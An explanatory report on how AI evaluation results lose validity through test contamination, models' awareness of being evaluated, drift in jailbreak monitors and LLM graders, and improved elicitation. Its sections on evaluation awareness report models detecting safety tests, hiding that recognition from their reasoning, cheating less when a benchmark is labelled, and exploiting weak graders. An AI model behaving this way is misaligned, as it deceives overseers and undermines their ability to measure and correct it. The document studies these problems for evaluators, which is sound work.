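If a model reproduces a programmer's exact comment in OpenAI's probe, that is strong evidence that it has seen the test item, because it is very unlikely to guess the wording. Failing to do so is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it. The probe also doesn't measure how much the score rose because of exposure.

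A canary string is a random sequence of characters that the test maker puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on some of the files. But people often copy test items without the string, so a clean result from either check doesn't rule out contamination. The string also doesn't keep the test out of training data if developers don't filter for it.

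Date splits compare a model's scores on items from before and after the end of its training data. The model may score lower on the newer items because it saw the older ones in training, but the newer items may also be harder. An older model can help separate these two causes if its training data ended before any of the items appeared. Suppose that a new model scores 80% on 200 old items and 60% on 200 new ones, while the older model scores 50% and 42%. The older model's gap of 8 points reflects difficulty, so about 12 of the new model's 20 points may come from exposure. If the four results are independent, the standard error of that estimate is 6.7 points, so even a large effect is hard to confirm with a few hundred items.

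Testers can also rewrite items, for instance by changing the names and numbers in a problem or rewording a harmful request. If the score drops, the model was probably relying on the original wording. The rewritten items have to be as difficult as the originals, which testers should check by having solvers who have seen neither version try both. A model that has memorised the solution method will pass the rewritten items too, so a steady score only rules out reliance on the exact wording.

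### Safety prompt sets

The evidence on contamination is much better for coding and mathematics than for sets of harmful prompts. One reason may be that contamination is harder to define for safety prompts. Developers are supposed to train their models to refuse harmful requests, so training on such prompts is not necessarily cheating. But the model also needs to refuse similar requests that it was not trained on.

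Exposure may not always spoil a test. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, covers ToxicChat, a dataset of real questions to chatbots. Models trained on older collections of harmful content did poorly at detecting toxicity in it. Those models were detectors rather than chatbots, but learning one style of harmful text didn't prepare them for another. The survey also discusses the LifeTox dataset. According to the LifeTox paper, existing safety datasets rely too much on prompts written to attack a model, which makes them predictable and repetitive. If the prompts are very similar, a model can learn the pattern without seeing any test items.

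A developer could measure the effect directly by writing new harmful requests of the same kinds and comparing results on the old and new sets, but this takes many requests. If exposure has halved the unsafe rate on the old set, from 8% to 4%, the developer needs about 550 old and 550 new requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many safety sets are smaller.

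### Private and refreshed tests

Test makers can keep items secret or replace them regularly. OpenAI recommends privately written tests and gives its own GDPval as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks, and trained reviewers grade the answers. LiveBench takes the second approach and draws its questions from recent sources, according to Ulurmak and Kurban.

The survey of 60 test suites found no sign that private ones saturate more slowly, as we would expect if contamination were a serious problem, but it covered too few private suites to show whether they do. Even a larger sample might show little difference, because models can master a test without having seen it, as they did with FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI kept almost entirely private.

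The saturation index also wasn't designed to detect contamination. If all of the top five models were trained on the answers, the gap between their scores shrinks and the test looks saturated, but if only the best one was, the gap widens and the test looks less saturated.

Secrecy is still worth having, because a high score on a private test is better evidence of real ability than a high score on a public one. But it isn't permanent, because when outsiders run a private test on a model that a company hosts, the company's computers receive the questions. Secrecy also means fewer people can look for errors, and Tier 4's faults went uncorrected for most of a year.

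Frequent replacement creates a different problem. Anchor items stay in every version of the test, so models are more likely to have seen them than the other items. A test maker who publishes most of a test should therefore keep the anchors private.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers can ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined how well models can tell the difference in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which Çıtak (2025) summarised. A common score for such tasks is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. The blog pytholic lists scores of 0.795 for GPT-4o, 0.830 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.921 for people.

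The human score shows that most test transcripts contain enough clues to be identified as tests, and that those models missed some of the clues. Better models should find more of them, so a test may not last as long even if it doesn't change. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues want future test protocols to report evaluation awareness as a separate metric.

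A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Most of the other figures therefore come from reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, and counting how often the model writes that it may be in a test. This takes little effort, but it misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. To find that, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, which usually only the developer can do.

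### The trend across models

Awareness in reasoning text has increased sharply. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, recalled first seeing it arise unprompted in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1–2% of cases. He found the signs in OpenAI's o3 significantly stronger. The post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives figures for Claude models, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured o3 at different stages of its training:

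| Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 | 1–3% | 10–15% |
| o3 at the start and end of one training phase | 2% | 20.6% |

The tests in the two rows differ, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. The o3 result is more surprising. The training phase used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve o3's capabilities. It included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, yet o3 became ten times more likely to remark that it might be in one. On capability tests, the rate of such remarks stayed at zero.

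Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since in one environment metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

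Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The finding comes from the lab Neo Research. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

At some point the counts stop being reliable. When Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's awareness of being tested was so high that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. According to the same post on evaluation awareness, researchers who examined Claude Mythos's internal activity found that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. A low count for a new model may therefore mean that the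 model is less aware or that its awareness no longer appears in its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a related problem, that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

OpenAI addressed the problem in a statement on 3 December 2026. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether test results hold outside the test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises the company's position that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

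### Does recognition change behaviour?

Evaluation awareness distorts a test's result only if recognising the test makes the model behave differently from how it behaves in real use.

Some experiments show that models behave differently when told they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that gives a model an opportunity to cheat, and added a line stating that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, dropped only from 57% to 53%. Days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that keep cheating even when the test is obvious, and the new model made it out of date after four days.

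The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A second observation is consistent with them, though. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with weaknesses in its scoring. From this and other evidence, peralice suspects that the model is about as willing to exploit weak graders as Claude Opus 5.5, but is better at recognising environments designed to catch it.

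Researchers can also try to make a model less aware of a test. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. The model then mentioned a test in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing the signal may have disturbed other things as well, so reduced awareness of the test may not explain the whole increase, but a developer that relied on the original result would have reported no misbehaviour.

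Apollo and OpenAI took a third approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, because a statement in the prompt may make a model suspicious. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 explains the method in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what the automatic grader rewards. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late version of o3, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that it rewarded honesty.

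The main contrary evidence comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, greatly raised or lowered its success rate.

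Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models guess the purpose of a test and sometimes guess wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. In an example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, a model realises that it is in an alignment test but concludes that the test rewards obedience, so it follows a dangerous instruction that it should have refused. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is.

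These findings don't necessarily conflict with peralice's. The line peralice added revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. The models and tasks also differed. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's belief about what a test rewards matters more than knowing that it is a test. Such beliefs are also harder to measure, since a model can hold many different ones.

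In some cases awareness doesn't seem to matter. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model answers a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it may have an incentive to change. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Such a result is still usable as long as the tester repeats the comparison for the next model.

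### Why new items may not restore a test

A short formula separates the two things that a tester needs to know. Let $p$ be the rate of unsafe behaviour when a model doesn't recognise a test, $q$ the rate when it does, and $r$ the share of test runs in which it does. The measured rate is

$$m = (1-r)\,p + r\,q$$

and its error is $m - p = -r\,(p-q)$. This takes $p$ as the rate in real use, which is reasonable if models rarely suspect a test there. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public use.

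Suppose that $p$ is 8% and $q$ is 2%. If the model recognises 2% of the runs, the test measures 7.9%, which is nearly right. The result falls to 6.8% if the model recognises 20% of the runs, and to 3.2% if it recognises 80%. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, as in the survey test, the error is zero however many runs the model recognises. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the model looks worse in tests, as it did for Hsu and Arnesen.

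New items remove the error from contamination because the model hasn't seen them, but they reduce the error from evaluation awareness only if they lower $r$. A new item written by the same people, with the same kind of invented company, convenient temptation and implausible files, will look just as much like a test as the old one. The test maker has to change the style and setting, then check that models recognise the new version less often. The improvement may not last long, because the next model may notice clues that the present one misses.

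One alternative is to use prompts from real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes this partly because models may recognise hand-written prompts as tests. However, public conversations can enter training data like any other public text, so testers who use them to make a test harder to recognise may also make it more contaminated.

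Contamination and awareness also call for different timing. Test makers can plan for contamination because it depends on when the items became public and when developers collect new training data. A fresh batch of items before each major release would deal with most of it. Awareness depends on how a developer trains each model. It rose tenfold within one phase of o3's training, and its effect on cheating changed greatly between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A fixed schedule would suit such abrupt changes poorly, so each new model should be checked for awareness.

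One check is to run part of the test with and without a statement of what it measures. About 30 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%, but the same chance of detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 of each. A developer could therefore use a small check set to detect large changes, but not to show that nothing has changed.

The check can miss the effect of awareness, because a model that already recognises the test won't react to the added statement. If the model behaves the same in both versions, awareness may not affect its behaviour, or it may have recognised the test both times. If it recognises the test in only some of the unlabelled runs, the effect looks smaller than it is. For example, if Fable 5.2 had recognised a third of peralice's unlabelled runs by itself, and cheated in 7% of those, its cheating rate in the remaining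 runs would have been about 48%, rather than the overall 34%.

The tester needs evidence from outside the test to resolve this. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Apollo Research has asked for access to models at earlier stages, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main limits of testing only the final version of a model. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine models during training, testing and internal use. Earlier versions of a model may be less aware of tests and so provide a useful comparison, although they differ from the final version in other ways. Records of real use avoid that problem, but they contain few examples of the rare and serious misbehaviour that many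 safety tests are designed to find.

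## How quickly do monitors and automated graders drift?

Records of real use come largely from monitors, which also drift. One jailbreak detector, left unchanged, missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% within nine months. Automated graders can change suddenly when someone updates the language model that does the grading.

### Three causes of drift

The most familiar cause of drift is a change in the inputs. Attackers find new jailbreaks and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so a monitor trained in February receives different prompts in November. Only five of the 210 safety test suites that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover well-documented failures of machine learning such as a shift in the inputs.

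Concept shift also makes monitors outdated. When a company adopts stricter rules for users under 18, as OpenAI did in its August tests, a monitor keeps applying the old rules until someone retrains it on new labels. Writing the new rules into a grader's instructions may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they mostly kept their verdicts when the definition of safety in their instructions differed from their own.

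Finally, the developer may change the model being monitored. Some monitors read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Further training changes those numbers, so the same prompt can give the monitor different input. A monitor that reads only the model's answers has a similar problem if the new version writes in a different style.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

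Suppose an operator sets a monitor's threshold so that 0.1% of harmless messages score above it. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above their mean. Then a security flaw makes the news, many people ask innocent questions about it, and harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation. With the threshold unchanged, the false-alarm rate is

$$1-\Phi(3.09-0.5) = 1-\Phi(2.59) \approx 0.48\%$$

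where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ten million harmless messages a day, the monitor raises 48,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such shifts. If the operator had allowed 5% false alarms, the same shift would have raised the rate to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the allowed rate rather than nearly five times. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* reports a similar rise in false alarms in a simulation of security sensors on optical fibres. As background noise slowly changed, a fixed threshold with a 5% target produced 11.1% false alarms. Recomputing the threshold on recent signals known to be harmless reduced the rate to 3.3%.

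A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. If harmless scores fall by half a standard deviation, the monitor raises only about 1,700 false alarms a day, which looks like an improvement. But attack scores may have fallen too. If attacks used to average 4.5 standard deviations above the original harmless mean, with the same spread, the monitor caught 92% of them. After the same fall, it catches 82%, and reviewers see no sign of the extra missed attacks.

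### A jailbreak detector over ten months

The best record of a language-model monitor losing accuracy is *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025). They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. Over the whole period, this fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while one retrained weekly caught 99.7%.

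Having people label every prompt each week would be far too expensive, so Piet and colleagues also had the detector label the new prompts and trained the next version on those labels. This worked just as well, at 99.7%. In the last month of data, retraining monthly gave the same result as retraining weekly.

Self-labelling did much worse when the first detector had only one week of human-labelled data. These are the detection rates in that case, with 0.3% of harmless prompts flagged:

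| Retraining | With human labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The retraining interval hardly mattered when the labels came from humans. A detector retrained on its own labels every two months was no better than one that was never retrained. At a looser threshold, which flagged 1% of harmless prompts, retraining on its own labels did slightly worse than no retraining (97.5% at best, against 98.0%). Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

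The fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, but those two figures are not enough to set a recalibration interval. Suppose the operator can tolerate missing 1% of jailbreaks. If the miss rate rose in a straight line, it passed 1% after about six weeks. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it passed 1% after more than four months.

The dataset may also understate how fast attacks change. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates on one website, weighted by users' votes. As a result, much of the drift consists of known templates becoming more or less popular. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

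Regular retraining did little to help the detector catch new kinds of attack that appeared suddenly. On two kinds of machine-generated attack that were missing from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful answers. A second monitor, which classifies a prompt by its effect on a model instead of its wording, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate on the ordinary jailbreaks, but its performance didn't decline over the ten months.

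### Do probes survive a new model version?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Probes take little compute to run, but each one is fitted to a particular model, so a developer needs to know whether an old probe still works after the model is updated.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes trained on a base model often still work on its successors. He trained probes on four base models, which have had only their initial training, to detect harmful requests. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a reasoning model made by distillation, which means training the base model on the outputs of a stronger one.

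The direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones rotated by 17° to 35° in the successor models, but the probes' AUROC for telling them apart changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A probe can still work after a rotation because it measures only movement along its own direction. If nothing else changed, rotation by an angle $\theta$ would leave a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the probe's separation between the two groups. For the distilled models, that fraction was 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy, so a developer can't decide whether to retrain a probe by measuring only how far the activations have moved.

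An old threshold can stop working even if the AUROC is stable. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same but false alarms would multiply. A small loss in AUROC can also greatly reduce the share of unsafe prompts that a strict threshold catches. Suppose unsafe prompts score three standard deviations above safe ones on average, with normal distributions of equal spread. The AUROC is 0.983, and a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate catches 46% of unsafe prompts. If the AUROC drops by 0.015, the largest loss that Tsatsos measured, the threshold catches only 32%, even after the operator resets it to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1%.

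There are other reasons for caution. The probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a probe that performs the same after an update may still be a poor monitor. Tsatsos also fed the prompts in as plain text, without the formatting that chat systems add. He cites earlier work on deliberately backdoored models in which similar detectors carried over between models with the same base but not to models with a different one, so a new base model calls for a new probe.

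The position at which a probe reads activations may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes for a different property, a text's authorship. Probes that read activations at the words of the text lost little performance when researchers moved them between the base and final versions of a model. At the last position before the model answers, even probes trained on the final version recovered authorship less well on at least one set of texts in four of six model families. If safety probes behave similarly, retraining won't fully restore a probe that reads only the last position.

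### What happens when a grader is replaced

A new grader can change a model's score even if every answer stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared graders of different sizes and versions on four datasets. The only upgrade that reliably improved accuracy was from a very small Qwen3 model to the next size. Successive versions of MiniMax's models were not reliably more accurate. Stronger graders were less influenced by the length and order of answers, but they still had both biases.

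People often assume that newer graders are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. They describe a grader's score for an item as

$$s = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the grader's assessment of the item on each criterion, $w$ is the weight of each criterion, $b$ is a constant offset, and $g$ turns the total into a score. A new version of the grader can change any of these. A different $b$ moves the whole scale, and different weights change the order of the items. If $g$ becomes too flat, good and bad items get the same score.

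All three problems turned up:

| Change of grader | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% replaced | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Scale moved |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | Order changed |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 93% of scores identical |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because a grader doesn't give exactly the same scores twice. The version change accounts for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of the turnover, respectively.

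The average shift is least informative for Gemma. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to every score would not correct them. The new Mistral grader still wrote specific comments about each proposal, and someone who read only those comments would have found nothing wrong. It could also still tell good code from bad. A grader that passes a check on one kind of material may therefore fail on another.

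These experiments didn't involve safety scores, but shifts of the same size could matter a great deal in safety grading. In a later test, Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of proposals and by 0.73 on a larger one. Suppose a safety grader marks 5% of a model's answers as unsafe and its harm scores follow a normal distribution. If a new version scored every answer 0.45 standard deviations higher, it would mark 11.6% as unsafe. With a shift of 0.73, it would mark 18%. A developer could easily mistake either increase for a sharp decline in the model's safety.

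### Checking graders against people

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader on a check set before it scores anything important. Theirs has 48 proposals, some clearly sound and some with known flaws, and takes about 200 calls to the grader. The developer looks for the most serious problem first:

- If more than half of the scores are identical, or the grader barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the developer shouldn't use it.
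- If the old and new versions rank the items less consistently than either version does when run twice, the developer should rescore the old results or keep the old grader.
- If only the scale has moved, and more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, a correction to the scores may be enough.

A correction often leaves some errors. With GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal met the pass mark in 33% of cases before correction and 19% after. Disagreement on the check set had been only 12.5%. The check set's items need to resemble the material the grader will score, and a borderline result needs a larger check.

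A company may not know that its grader has changed, because the provider can update it without notice. When average scores fall, either the product has got worse or the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current grader rescores one of these items at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect them, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader must have changed.

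Li tried this on general quality scores by switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of answers. With 200 human-scored items and one rescored after every fifth answer, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs. Detection took about 500 answers on average, or 100 rescorings. With 50 items and one rescoring per 20 answers, the method detected the switch in four runs.

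The statistical test matters as much as the items. According to Li, companies commonly rerun a standard test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Each rerun adds another chance of error, so 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Li uses a betting method instead. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the grader has changed. After each rescoring it multiplies the stake by a factor $e_i$, which is above 1 if the result supports the bet and below 1 if it doesn't:

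$$W_n = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n$$

If the grader has not changed, each factor averages 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, no matter how often anyone checks it. Li ran ten bets at once, one in each direction for five scoring criteria, and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 10%, so each bet had to reach 100 to raise an alarm. Only 2 of 60 unchanged streams raised one.

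Checking a grader against human scores works only while those scores are still right. After a change in policy, people have to score the check set again. Adding more language models as graders doesn't replace this work, because graders can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgment, as Ulurmak and Kurban warn. The number of human labels also limits how small a change a check can detect. If a grader agrees with people on 90% of 200 items, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a later check would probably reveal a fall to 80% but not to 88%.

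### What happened to prediction models in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest records of this kind of drift. Research on their prediction models covers years of use and compares each prediction with what happened to the patient, though most of it is older and the models are not language models.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. One reason was that kidney injury became less common. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, its rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions.

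The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001, at the start of a study in Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%, so its prediction had gone from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. Surgery had become safer, but the model was still based on older results.

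Change can also be sudden. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sepsis warning model raised 43% more alerts in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that staff temporarily switched it off.

Davis's group at Vanderbilt University published its method for detecting such changes in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020). The system keeps a curve of predicted risk against actual outcomes and adjusts it with every new patient. Another program, Adwin, tracks the gap between the model's predictions and this curve and raises an alarm when the gap has grown. It also picks out the recent data that reflect the new conditions. The team then uses these data to choose the smallest adequate change, which may be to leave the model as it is, shift all its predictions by a constant, or reshape the relationship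 between predicted and actual risk.

In the 2025 study, Davis and colleagues applied this system to three models of complications after surgery. They trained the models on 2013 data and followed them through 1.6 million operations over the next ten years:

| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
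| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

A yearly schedule would have meant about 30 recalibrations instead of 12. It would still have been too slow in 2020, when two of the models each needed recalibrating twice. Recalibration kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia close to the actual rates, but it didn't restore those models' original accuracy in classifying patients. It also affected groups of patients differently, and in some cases widened the gap between men and women. Similarly, an operator who recalibrates a safety monitor on all its traffic together could fix the overall false-alarm rate but leave it too high in, say, one language.

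### Fixed schedules or detected drift?

Davis's group argues for updating a model when its performance declines rather than on set dates. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) called updating on predefined schedules inefficient and sometimes detrimental. Many medical models are still updated on a schedule. QRISK, which estimates the risk of heart disease, is updated every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

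Updating an instrument that has not drifted can make it worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a hospital where the death rate stayed constant. Every updating method tested predicted risk less accurately than the original model, because each update fitted the model to chance variation in the latest patients.

Recalibrating a monitor's threshold every day on a small sample may add more error than drift would have caused. If an operator wants 0.1% false alarms and recomputes the threshold on 10,000 recent harmless messages, only about ten of them determine where it falls, so the true false-alarm rate will typically be about a third above or below the target. With 100,000 messages, the typical error drops to about a tenth of the target.

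Frequent updating works better when the update is simple. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration, which adjusts a model's output without rebuilding it, beat the other strategies and was the least sensitive to the choice of interval. Similarly, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that shifting every prediction by a constant was more reliable than refitting the whole model when there were few recent outcomes and the error was about the same across all levels of risk.

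Neither approach works without enough new data. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) points out that a hospital can't correct some shifts until it has seen enough patients under the new conditions. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a COVID-19 paper, uses the latest 2,000 patients. A smaller group would have reflected recent changes sooner but given less precise estimates. Hospitals can prepare for changes announced in advance, such as new software or treatment guidelines. Likewise, an AI company knows when it is about to replace a model or a grader, so it can run a check before the switch instead of waiting for an alarm.

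The hospital method depends on learning the true outcome for every patient, usually within about 30 days. Operators of safety monitors rarely have comparable data. Reviewers look at the messages a monitor flags, so they find false alarms quickly, but hardly anyone reads the messages it lets through.

Random sampling finds few missed attacks when attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor misses 5% of attacks, there are about five missed attacks in every million messages, and reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged messages to find ten. They can find more by concentrating on messages that score just below the threshold, but this overlooks new kinds of attack that the monitor scores as completely harmless. A second monitor that works differently can help catch those. Piet and colleagues' second monitor caught 75% of the jailbreaks that their main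 detector missed and that led to harmful answers.

Operators can detect some drift without labels. Since nearly all messages are harmless, the average score of all traffic is close to the average harmless score. In the earlier example, that average rose by half a standard deviation, which is five times the standard error of a sample of 100 messages. An operator could notice such a shift within minutes if the comparison accounts for normal variation by hour and day. Someone would still have to read some of the messages to learn whether harmless users had changed their habits or an attack was under way.

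An operator cannot detect concept shift from unlabelled scores, and can learn little from them about missed attacks, which are too few to move the average. The operator therefore has to schedule human labelling of new cases, even if it also has a good drift detection system.

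## How long does a result hold for a model already tested?

A result can go out of date even when the test, the grader and the model stay the same, because people learn how to get better performance from the model. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The test's standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of deleting them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

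The 13.3% score understated what ordinary users could get from the model on the day of the test, because ChatGPT already used both settings. OpenAI did have an interest in a higher score, and the makers of ARC-AGI-3 kept their software generic to make comparisons fair.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do. It improves with better prompts and tools, larger computing budgets, fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) and connections to other systems. A company that hosts a model can also change the model itself without telling anyone.

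### Better prompts and tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many kinds of improvement on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ does as well with a new technique as an ordinary model trained with $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. In one example, a small model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a copy trained to judge answers picked the best. This beat a model trained with about 26 times as much computing. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the computing used in the original training.

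Some techniques need no training. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain of more than 26 on one language test, though less on others. Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they have little confidence in any single estimate, partly because the inventors of a technique may choose tests on which it does well.

Newer evidence comes from scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, runs models in several scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, that model scored 33.3% with a general-purpose scaffold and 42.2% with one built for the test. It scored 77.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at about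 half the cost, according to the page *Claude Code*. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code, so moving Opus 4.5 from the test's own scaffold to Claude Code raised the score by 35.6 points, as much as replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 within Claude Code. The leaderboard's staff also corrected a few grading errors by hand and then declared the test solved, according to its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

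Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model. In some cases, a better scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. But scaffolds that helped some models made others worse, so testers can't assume that one scaffold brings out the most in every model. The data cover too little time to show how fast scaffolds improve, which is what someone setting a retest date would most want to know.

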